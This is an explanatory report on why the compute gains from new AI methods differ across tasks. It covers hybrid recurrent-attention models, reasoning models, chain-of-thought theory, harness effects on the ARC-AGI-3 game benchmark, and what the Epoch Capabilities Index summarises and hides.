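| Recall one of 128 bits | 50% | 96% | 68% | 100% |
| Track 128 updates | 20% | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Track 128 updates, then recall one of 128 bits | 50% | 54% | 64% | 100% |

Switching from the transformer to the recurrent network makes recall worse and tracking better here, so no single multiplier could describe the change. The hybrid does well at both, which helps explain why developers have adopted the design. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from 2026, has three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

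The attention layers still seem to do most of the retrieval in a hybrid. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a hybrid read a text and then had to answer a question with either its attention memory or its recurrent state reset. The paper concludes that the model cannot look things up in its recurrent state.

### What happens in a full-sized model

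The gains differ less between abilities in models trained on ordinary text. Merrill and colleagues also built Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter version of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 in which recurrent layers replace three quarters of the attention layers. It reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% less compute, a compute multiplier of about 1.5. It matched Olmo 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with 49% less compute, a multiplier of about 2.

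Other scores moved in different directions. These are the results at the end of pretraining, when both models had used about the same compute:

| Group of tests | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Science and technology, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 |

If more compute would have raised the hybrid's code score, its multiplier for code at this stage was less than 1. But after further training on selected data, the hybrid scored slightly higher on code than Olmo 3 (32.9 against 32.1). The multiplier for a task can therefore depend on the training data as well as the architecture. When the team later trained both models on long worked solutions, the hybrid was 5.6 points ahead on MMLU but 3.4 points behind on AIME 2024, a difficult school maths contest. Merrill and colleagues suspect the training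 recipe, which they had developed for Olmo 3, suited the hybrid less well.

Olmo Hybrid also used an improved data mix and a different learning-rate schedule, so the architecture may not account for all of its gains. Still, Li and Merrill's analysis of the same two models fits the theory. The hybrid's advantage was about 61% larger on content words, such as nouns and verbs, than on function words, such as "the" and "of", and it almost vanished on long repeated passages.

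### Methods applied after pretraining

Post-training methods can produce much more uneven gains. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the gain from InstructGPT ranged from none to more than 3,900 times, and they found a similar pattern for many other techniques from 2020 to 2023.

| Method | Larger gains | Smaller gains |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | None on translation, although it had a translation tool |
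| Retrieving similar text from a database | About 43 on Wikipedia text | Almost none on two other text collections |
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests | About 2 on two question-answering tests |
| Further training on clean scientific text, then taking the most common of many answers | More than 2,000 on two maths tests | More than 6 on two science tests |

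Many of these figures are lower bounds. Toolformer, for example, beat GPT-3 on some tests even though GPT-3 had taken about 20 times more compute to train. The gain must therefore be more than 20, but its exact size is unknown without a larger ordinary model for comparison. Davidson and colleagues also relied on results from other people's papers. When they checked chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, they found smaller gains on newer models. The individual numbers are therefore rough, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 6 to 2,000.

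### Reasoning models

Chain of thought began as a prompting method, and developers now train reasoning models to use it. They use reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct answers, and the model learns to write long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known example.

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning models, or how much pretraining compute the improvement was worth. They used an S-shaped curve fitted to the benchmark scores and training compute of ordinary models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score.

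On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 scored as well as GPT-4o would have with about 9 times more pretraining compute. Across three maths and science benchmarks and several pairs of models, estimates of this multiplier ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

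The gain varied considerably between benchmarks. With a large budget for reasoning, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mock AIME contest as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing or editing text, which suggests a multiplier close to 1. In a wider set of benchmarks, about 10% showed essentially no improvement, including one that tests whether a model can guess a photograph's location. Scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points.

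Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning helps most when a computer can easily check the answer, because this gives a clear training signal. They also mention weak image understanding as a possible obstacle. Neither explanation covers every case, since reasoning models improved on one benchmark that uses images and on another that asks for creative answers to open-ended questions.

Some of the variation may come from the method. An S-shaped curve is flat near the top, so a small rise in a high score corresponds to a large increase in compute. On a standard curve from 0% to 100%, going from 90% to 95% takes about 3.7 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as going from 50% to 55%. Two benchmarks could therefore improve by the same number of percentage points but have very different multipliers.

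The figure of 10 also combines two kinds of computation. For Claude, roughly half the gain came from the training and half from letting the model write more before it answered. Extended reasoning made its output 10 to 20 times as long. Ho and Berg warn that they had few data points and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on, and that ignoring other progress in pretraining may have made their estimate too low.

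More recent studies measure the unevenness without converting it into compute. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) tests a technique that takes little compute, for models that answer without reasoning first. The technique improved 24 of 30 results on science, knowledge and general reasoning tests, typically by 0.1 to 3.2 points, but the gains on maths contests were generally larger.

The pattern of gains also seems partly repeatable. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compares reasoning models that different groups made from the same two small models, eight from one and ten from the other. Independent training runs tended to improve performance on the same problems. The results of earlier runs were a better predictor of which problems would improve than any signal available before training, such as how close the starting model already was to solving them. Forecasters could use this to estimate separate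 multipliers for different tasks, at least for methods already tried.

### Can the old model do it at all?

A reasoning model might only be better at finding answers that the original model could already produce occasionally. To test this, researchers let the original model try each problem many times. If it eventually solves as many problems as the reasoning model, the new training has reduced the number of attempts needed without extending what the model can do.

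*Beyond Compression* (2026) shows that the same kind of training can act like a compute saving on one set of maths problems and like a new ability on another. On the easier AMC contest, the original models could solve nearly everything with enough attempts, so post-training mostly reduced the number of attempts needed. On the harder AIME problems, the post-trained models solved some that the original models did not, even with many attempts. This doesn't prove that the original models could never solve them, because nobody can take infinitely many samples.

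Davidson and colleagues had the same difficulty with agents, programs that let a language model plan, store notes and use tools over many steps. Some of these agents played Minecraft or controlled laboratory equipment to synthesise chemicals. A language model alone can't do either, because it only outputs text and has no way to act on the world, so the team did not give these improvements a multiplier. Chain of thought is a harder case, because the model has the same input and output with and without it.

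### A problem that needs steps

Theorists have studied this question with problems that seem to require a long series of steps, each depending on the one before. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the shell game with five objects. The model gets a list of n rearrangements and has to work out their combined effect.

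The argument that a transformer can't solve this in one pass goes as follows:

1. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can do a great deal of work in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence.
2. If its internal numbers have limited precision, a circuit of logic gates can do the same computation with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Computer scientists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.
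3. The rearrangement problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, in which the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input length.
4. A standard conjecture holds that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If this is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the rearrangement problem at every length in a single pass.

Chain of thought removes this limit. The model can write down the arrangement after the first move, read it back, apply the next move and continue. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so n written steps give it n more sequential steps of computation.

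Li and colleagues prove the much more general result that a transformer of fixed depth can reproduce any circuit with T gates by writing T steps. At each step, it uses attention to retrieve the inputs to one gate, calculates the gate's output and writes it down for later use. If the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in the input length, this covers every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

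Li and colleagues show that writing a logarithmic number of steps does not take their models beyond the class of circuits that already limited them. They argue that if a model given an input of length n writes log₂ n steps, each either 0 or 1, there are only n possible chains, so a circuit could try them all in parallel without needing more layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly finds that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, while a number proportional to the input length adds considerably more.

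Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the rearrangement problem with and without written steps (chain of thought). Written steps also give a model more information during training, which could explain any improvement, so they trained a third group to predict the intermediate results without being able to write them down and read them back. Only the models with chain of thought solved the problem well. Without it, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing. On modular addition, which a computer can do in parallel, shallow models in the third group could handle inputs of moderate length.

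The architecture affects how many written steps a model needs. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that some hybrids need fewer than transformers, and its lower bounds don't depend on an unproven conjecture. For the combined tracking and recall task, Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can find the answer in one pass at any length. A recurrent network alone can't because its memory is too small, and a transformer can't if the conjecture about NC¹ is true.

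### Impossible at every length, possible at each one

Under these theorems, no single transformer of fixed depth can handle inputs of every length. They don't show that the multiplier is infinite on any real benchmark, because a benchmark has a longest question, and a developer with more compute can build a deeper or wider model to answer it.

The crudest way to do this is to memorise the answer for every possible input. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 120¹⁰, or about 6 × 10²⁰, possible lists of 10 rearrangements, and about 4 × 10⁴¹ possible lists of 20. A finite model could store all the answers in theory, but nobody could build it.

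A network can solve this particular problem in far fewer sequential steps by combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,000 takes 10 rounds, and a list of a million takes 20. A transformer with enough layers for those rounds could do this without writing anything down, so the multiplier for a given length might not be very large. Complexity theorists don't expect a similar shortcut for every serial problem. For example, working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit seems to require going through its layers in order, so the model would have to become much deeper as the circuit did.

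The proofs also concern what a network could compute with ideal parameters, which training may never find. In Merrill and colleagues' tests, the small transformer was right only 28% of the time after an input of 8 updates. The theorem can't explain a failure on such a short input, so difficulty in training must be part of the reason. Likewise, Li and colleagues prove that suitable parameters exist for a transformer with chain of thought, but not that training on ordinary data will produce them.

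Merrill and colleagues connect this question to scaling laws with a simple model of language. They assume that predicting text consists of many separate tasks and that a given design can't express a share ε of them compactly. For those tasks, it may still learn a large table of common cases. Let U be the loss on a task before the model learns it, Δ the reduction from learning an expressible task and Δ′ the reduction from learning an inexpressible one. The lowest loss the design can ever reach is then

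U − (1 − ε)Δ − εΔ′.

If Δ′ is smaller than Δ, the more expressive design has a lower limit. The old design can't get below its own limit with any amount of compute, so no finite multiplier exists there. If Δ′ equals Δ, the designs have the same limit, and the old one can always catch up with enough data and parameters.

Their experiments weakly favour the second possibility. The estimated limit was lower for the hybrid when they fitted every parameter freely, but lower for the transformer when they held the exponents fixed. They therefore found no clear evidence that the hybrid has a better limit, and think its advantage is more likely to be that it learns from fewer examples. A version of the hybrid that they expected to be less expressive scaled about equally well, which fits poorly with the theory as a whole. Average loss is also a weak test for a missing ability, because an ability that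 affects very few tokens would barely change the limit.

### When an average still works

Someone who needs to forecast only average performance can reply that none of this unevenness matters. In one simple case the reply is exactly right. Suppose the score on each task i rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with slope bᵢ, and the new design has a multiplier mᵢ for that task. If the average gives each task a weight wᵢ, the new design raises the average by as much as a single multiplier M would, where

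log M = Σ(wᵢ × bᵢ × log mᵢ) / Σ(wᵢ × bᵢ).

M is the same at every level of compute, no matter how much the individual multipliers differ. In the earlier example of language and control, M equals the geometric mean of the two multipliers, 4.5, only if both scores rise equally fast with compute. If the language score rises twice as fast as the control score, M is about 5.8.

M can be finite for the average score even when no amount of extra compute would let the old design match the new one on one of the tasks, because the old design could make up the difference by scoring higher on the others.

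The formula stops working when scores approach their maximum, because the slopes, and therefore the weights, change. It also works only if the mix of tasks stays stable. Ho and Berg note that benchmarks consist mostly of the questions reasoning models are best at, those with definite answers that are easy to check. A multiplier averaged over those benchmarks would probably be too high for work in which success is harder to judge. An average is also a poor guide to any job that fails if one essential part fails, because the smallest multiplier may matter more than the mean.

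To predict future averages, a forecaster also has to assume that new designs will keep arriving at the same rate and with similar effects. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on many benchmarks, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The acceleration came roughly when reasoning models appeared. The index registered the new method's effect, but a forecaster extending the earlier trend would have missed almost half of each later year's progress.

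An average across tasks may be the wrong quantity to forecast when a decision depends on a particular ability. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* lists its reliance on an ill-defined "average task" as a serious limitation and recommends measuring performance directly on tests of dangerous capabilities instead.

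## What happened to game playing as language models improved?

Game playing is the usual example of an ability that a new paradigm left behind. In the 2010s, programs trained by reinforcement learning beat the best human players at several games but could do little else. Language models later learned to write essays and software, but in March 2026 the best of them scored 0.5% on a set of small puzzle games that ordinary people can figure out in minutes. By September, one model scored 62.7%, and 99.9% when the software around it let it keep its earlier reasoning.

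### Practice and first contact

DeepMind's DQN learned to play Atari games in 2013 from screen pixels and the score. AlphaZero, in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go and mastered each game by playing against itself. MuZero, in 2019, was not given the rules and learned to predict what it needed for planning, such as the reward and a good next move. In 2020, Agent57 became the first program to beat a standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set.

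These programs got good at a game by playing it a very large number of times. The 2015 version of DQN played each Atari game for the equivalent of about 38 days, and each game required training a separate network.

The tests that language models failed in early 2026 instead measured how quickly a player can make sense of a game it has never seen. The older programs never had this skill, so it is misleading to say that AI could play games in 2020 and then lost the ability. Language models were, however, much worse at unfamiliar games than at most other things people tried them on.

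### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The best-known test of this skill is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 short games, 25 of which anyone can play. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for a competition.

At each turn the player sees one or more frames, each a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The game then waits for the player to press a key, undo or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, and tried to make each game unlike any existing one.

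The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a level takes the agent a actions and the human baseline is h, the agent's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

Thinking and tool use don't lower the score. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15. Unfinished levels score zero.

Because the scoring formula squares efficiency, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. Official runs stop at five times the baseline. An agent that finished every level could therefore go from 4% to 100% by becoming five times as efficient, so part of any sudden rise may come from the formula.

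The human score of 100% is also a reference point that a typical person would not reach. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two finished it. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

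### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of any frontier model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better in the spring. To find out why, ARC Prize examined 160 of their replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus saw that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but never combined the two actions to copy the target picture. The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.

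Sometimes a model won a level despite misunderstanding the game's rules. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. It never found the real rule, which it needed for the second level.

Scores then rose quickly. The table gives official results on the semi-private games from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It also includes later standard-harness scores, which the foundation announced on 4 December and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. A harness is the software that passes a model its observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The standard harness is the same for every company's models.

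| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

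For the OpenAI and Google models from September onwards, the last column comes from a "provider adapter", a harness that uses the memory features each company built for its own models. The list doesn't show which harness produced Fable 5.2's 97.7%. Fable is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in one column and behind it in the other, so the order of the two best models depends on the set-up.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

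Models that score about the same on other puzzles can score very differently on these games. In ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's previous benchmark, a model has to find the rule that turns one grid into another, with no exploration. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on it and Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.3%, but Argon scored more than six times as high as GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. The gap is even wider between two cheaper models. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.4%. Differences in harness may account for some of that gap.

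### What the harness was throwing away

OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July because the same model had been solving open problems in mathematics. The company found that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

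The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 40 grids at most, and some levels take a person hundreds of moves.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning, and it replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long and carries on from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one sixth as much output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that its model is better than its score. But ARC Prize later ran its own comparison with GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games and found a large effect as well:

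| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly matters with the adapter, but under the standard harness a little reasoning is worse than none. A likely explanation is that a model with private reasoning switched off reasons in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

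The table also suggests that retained reasoning doesn't explain the whole improvement. The adapter raised the score by more than 60 points even with effort set to none, when there should be little private reasoning to retain. Better handling of long histories probably explains much of that gain.

These results cast doubt on part of ARC Prize's spring diagnosis. It had treated winning a level without learning the game as a failure of the models. A model that loses its reasoning after every move could easily behave that way, even if it was capable of learning.

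ARC Prize still reports the standard score because it tests every company's models under the same conditions, and because the foundation thinks a truly general AI should cope with those conditions. Under them, a model has to select what to write down. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra developed its own shorthand for recording the positions of objects and its planned moves. Some of the rise in the standard score may therefore come from better note-taking.

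### Better models or better harnesses?

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, varied the model and the harness separately. He built four agents around Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, each with access to files and Python:

1. The first had to keep a written description of how the game worked.
2. The second also had to maintain a program that simulated the game.
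3. The third did the same, with regular prompts to simplify the program.
4. The fourth also had tools that replayed every recorded move and checked whether the simulation reproduced each frame exactly.

Each agent played the 25 public games once with each of two models, at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Model and effort | Description | Simulation | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
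| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The stronger model and the higher effort helped every agent. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 added about 24 points on average, and raising the effort added about 14. At a given setting, the best and worst agents were 5 to 14 points apart, less than Rodionov had expected. The verification agent always came first, but it used roughly two to three times as many resources as the simplest one.

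In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the simplest agent finished all 183 public levels and took 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. It scored 96, compared with 99 for the verification agent.

These comparisons understate how much a harness can matter, because all four agents already had persistent files, a continuing conversation and the ability to run code. The gap between any of these agents and the standard harness is far larger. GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% on the semi-private games with the standard harness and between 31 and 54 on the public games with Rodionov's agents. The public games are easier, but that can't account for much of the difference, because Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the standard harness.

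Other teams got similar results by adding more structure. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened in the game, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, they reached 99%, compared with 43% for the same two models in an ordinary coding tool. However, they reran low-scoring games with the stronger model and kept the higher score, which inflates the result.

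A harness can also contain a lot of its designer's insight. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game, a harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, BP35, the same model scored 0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that harness scores on familiar games are a poor guide to scores on unfamiliar ones.

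*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tested whether models could do this engineering themselves. Each model wrote a harness, played five games through it and revised the code twice. The researchers scored every version on 20 other games. Across 27 attempts, the scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect. The two revisions added an average of 8.4 points on the five practice games but only 2.8 on the others (95% interval: −1.4 to 7.4). Harnesses that people helped to design had already reached 100 on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the models had plenty of room to improve.

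Small pieces of human guidance were still useful in the autumn. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reports that a general-purpose agent scored lower than one organised around ARC-AGI-3, including with GPT-5.6 Sol, although the specialised agent had no extra information about the rules. Having a script restart the game after each loss, instead of leaving that to the model, closed 34% to 60% of the gap.

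The next generation of models needed less of this help. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on the harder semi-private games with an adapter that only manages its memory and includes no strategy for these games. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would move into the models and the companies' own software, citing chain of thought as an idea that already had.

### Turn-based puzzles and real-time games

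None of these results tests fast reactions. The ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based in order to test reasoning instead of reflexes, and the standard harness describes each frame in text, so the model doesn't have to interpret a picture. By contrast, an Atari agent such as DQN worked from pixels and chose about 15 actions a second.

Language models have also made progress on commercial games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, beat the card game Slay the Spire by operating a computer, and solved the first stages of the puzzle game Baba Is You. The business professor Ethan Mollick showed it winning a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2. That game came out after the model's training data ended, so memorised solutions can't explain the win, though the training data may well have covered the first game in the series.

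These games are much longer and richer than ARC-AGI-3, and the Pokémon result shows that at least one model can play from images. But in Baba Is You and in the fights in Pokémon and Slay the Spire, the player has unlimited time to choose each move, so success at them is weak evidence that a model could play a racing game or a shooter.

Speed is the clearest obstacle. In Rodionov's first study, the median run on a single ARC-AGI-3 game took 4 hours and 26 minutes. The foundation's human testers tried about nine games in 90 minutes, or one every ten minutes. An agent that slow would lose real-time games however well it understood the rules.

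A model might get around this by writing a small, fast program to play for it. ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra do something similar when it had access to a code interpreter. In a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict how patrols would move. Those programs planned moves for a game that waits for each move. Steering a character from a live video feed would also require fast perception, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test.

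A forecaster should therefore treat working out unfamiliar turn-based games and controlling fast games as separate capabilities. Language models went from near zero to the human baseline at working out unfamiliar turn-based games in 2026, but their ARC-AGI-3 scores are not evidence that they also improved at controlling fast ones.

### Why the ability lagged

The test set-up explains a large part of the low scores. GPT-5.4 scored up to 54 on the public games when run in Rodionov's agents, and it could not have trained on those games because it came out before them. Much of the ability needed for these games therefore already existed in March, but it didn't show in the standard harness's scores because that harness provided no tools and discarded the model's reasoning.

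The harness doesn't explain all of the improvement, because scores also rose when it stayed the same, from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months and then to 81.2%. Progress on BP35, the game where a harness didn't help Opus 4.6, also suggests that the models got better. Rodionov's eight runs with GPT-5.4 scored between 0.07 and 25 on that game. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the verification agent finished every level.

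Training data is the hardest explanation to check. GPT-5.6 came out after the public games, so it may have been trained on them. Memorising those games would help much less on the semi-private ones, which the designers deliberately made different. But a company could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. While solving a puzzle from those benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 used the standard ARC numbering for colours, although its instructions didn't include it.

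If practice on similar games produced most of the rise, the improvement may not extend far beyond small grid puzzles. ARC Prize doesn't take that view and calls GPT-6 Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", though it notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real situations. The Slay the Spire result is some evidence that the improvement extends beyond such puzzles.

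The design of language models looks like the weakest explanation for the lag. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models could automate a field only if they had enough knowledge of it and could check their answers exactly, and that they showed "limited ability to cover novel domains". Five months later, a model of the same broad kind matched the human baseline. OpenAI hasn't published all the changes between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, so there may be new ideas in the training, but the systems that closed the gap were, like their predecessors, language models that reason, take notes and sometimes write code.

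The newer paradigm also did not fully replace the older one. Reasoning models still depend on reinforcement learning, as DQN and AlphaZero did, but their training starts from a network that already contains a lot of knowledge about the world. That knowledge may be why a model can learn a game's rules in a few dozen moves instead of 38 days.

A score close to zero, like the 0.5% in March, gives a forecaster almost no information about how far away success is. The compute in the largest training runs has recently been growing by less than a factor of two every six months, so someone who read 0.5% as a measure of distance would have expected success to take years. It would have been even more wrong to conclude that language models could never learn the games, and that no finite multiplier therefore existed.

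By April, one harness had raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1% with no change to the model, which showed that at least some of the zeros came from how people were running the test.

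## What does a single capability score measure, and what does it hide?

A single capability score measures how well a language model does on benchmarks compared with other language models. It is a useful summary because models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on most others. But that pattern comes from models with similar designs, so it is a poor guide to how a very different design would perform.

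### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark can't separate two models if it is so easy that both get nearly everything right, or so hard that both score close to zero. No single test therefore covers many years of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses this by combining many tests into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach.

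The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different papers. Each model m has a capability C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b))).

This formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises around that point.

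Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, the original version of the grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above both, so the predictions are:

- WeirdML: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.08 × 4.6)) = 59%
- ARC-AGI: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) = 72%

A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A 10-point rise in ECI from there should add 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

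A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match the known scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. The fit uses only benchmark results, not each model's release date, maker or training compute.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

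### How well one number fits

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted this formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The fitted scores accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in the actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. Because the fit used these same actual scores, the percentages show how well one number summarises the data, not how well it predicts new results.

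Models with the same index can have different abilities. Epoch AI lists three models from 2025 whose ECIs are all about 138.6. On a mock version of the AIME maths contest, Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning scored 40%, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 64% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73%.

Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs, using rank correlations. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model's rank on a coding benchmark predicts its rank on a maths benchmark nearly as well as its rank on another maths benchmark does.

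The age of the models explains part of this agreement. A 2025 model outscores GPT-2 on almost any test, so two benchmarks that cover six years of models will correlate strongly even if they measure different things. Epoch AI also required only five shared models for each pair, which makes the individual correlations noisy.

Principal component analysis is another way to check how many dimensions the data have. A principal component is a weighted sum of scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half of the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it is roughly an average of the scores.

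A second component is only slightly larger than random data would produce, and the rest look like noise. Models that score high on the second component are good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weaker on video, visual physics and the hardest maths. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the top five models on it were all Claude models and the bottom five were all from OpenAI.

Missing scores may make these results look tidier than they should. Principal component analysis needs a complete table, so Epoch AI filled in each missing score using the five most similar models in the data. This tends to strengthen whatever pattern those models already share.

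### One ability or several?

Researchers disagree about how many abilities it takes to explain language models' scores. Most use factor analysis, which tries to explain the correlations between tests by a few hidden abilities. Burnell and colleagues examined 29 models in 2023 and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In the same year, Ilić found only one general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports a single factor, which accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) instead splits broad abilities such as reasoning into several narrower ones.

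The 2023 results conflict less than they seem to. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Burnell's comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. These correlations could mean that the three factors reflect one broader ability. Ilić and Gignac returned to the question in 2024 and found a general factor plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Psychologists often describe human intelligence as a similar hierarchy, with general ability at the top and more specific abilities below.

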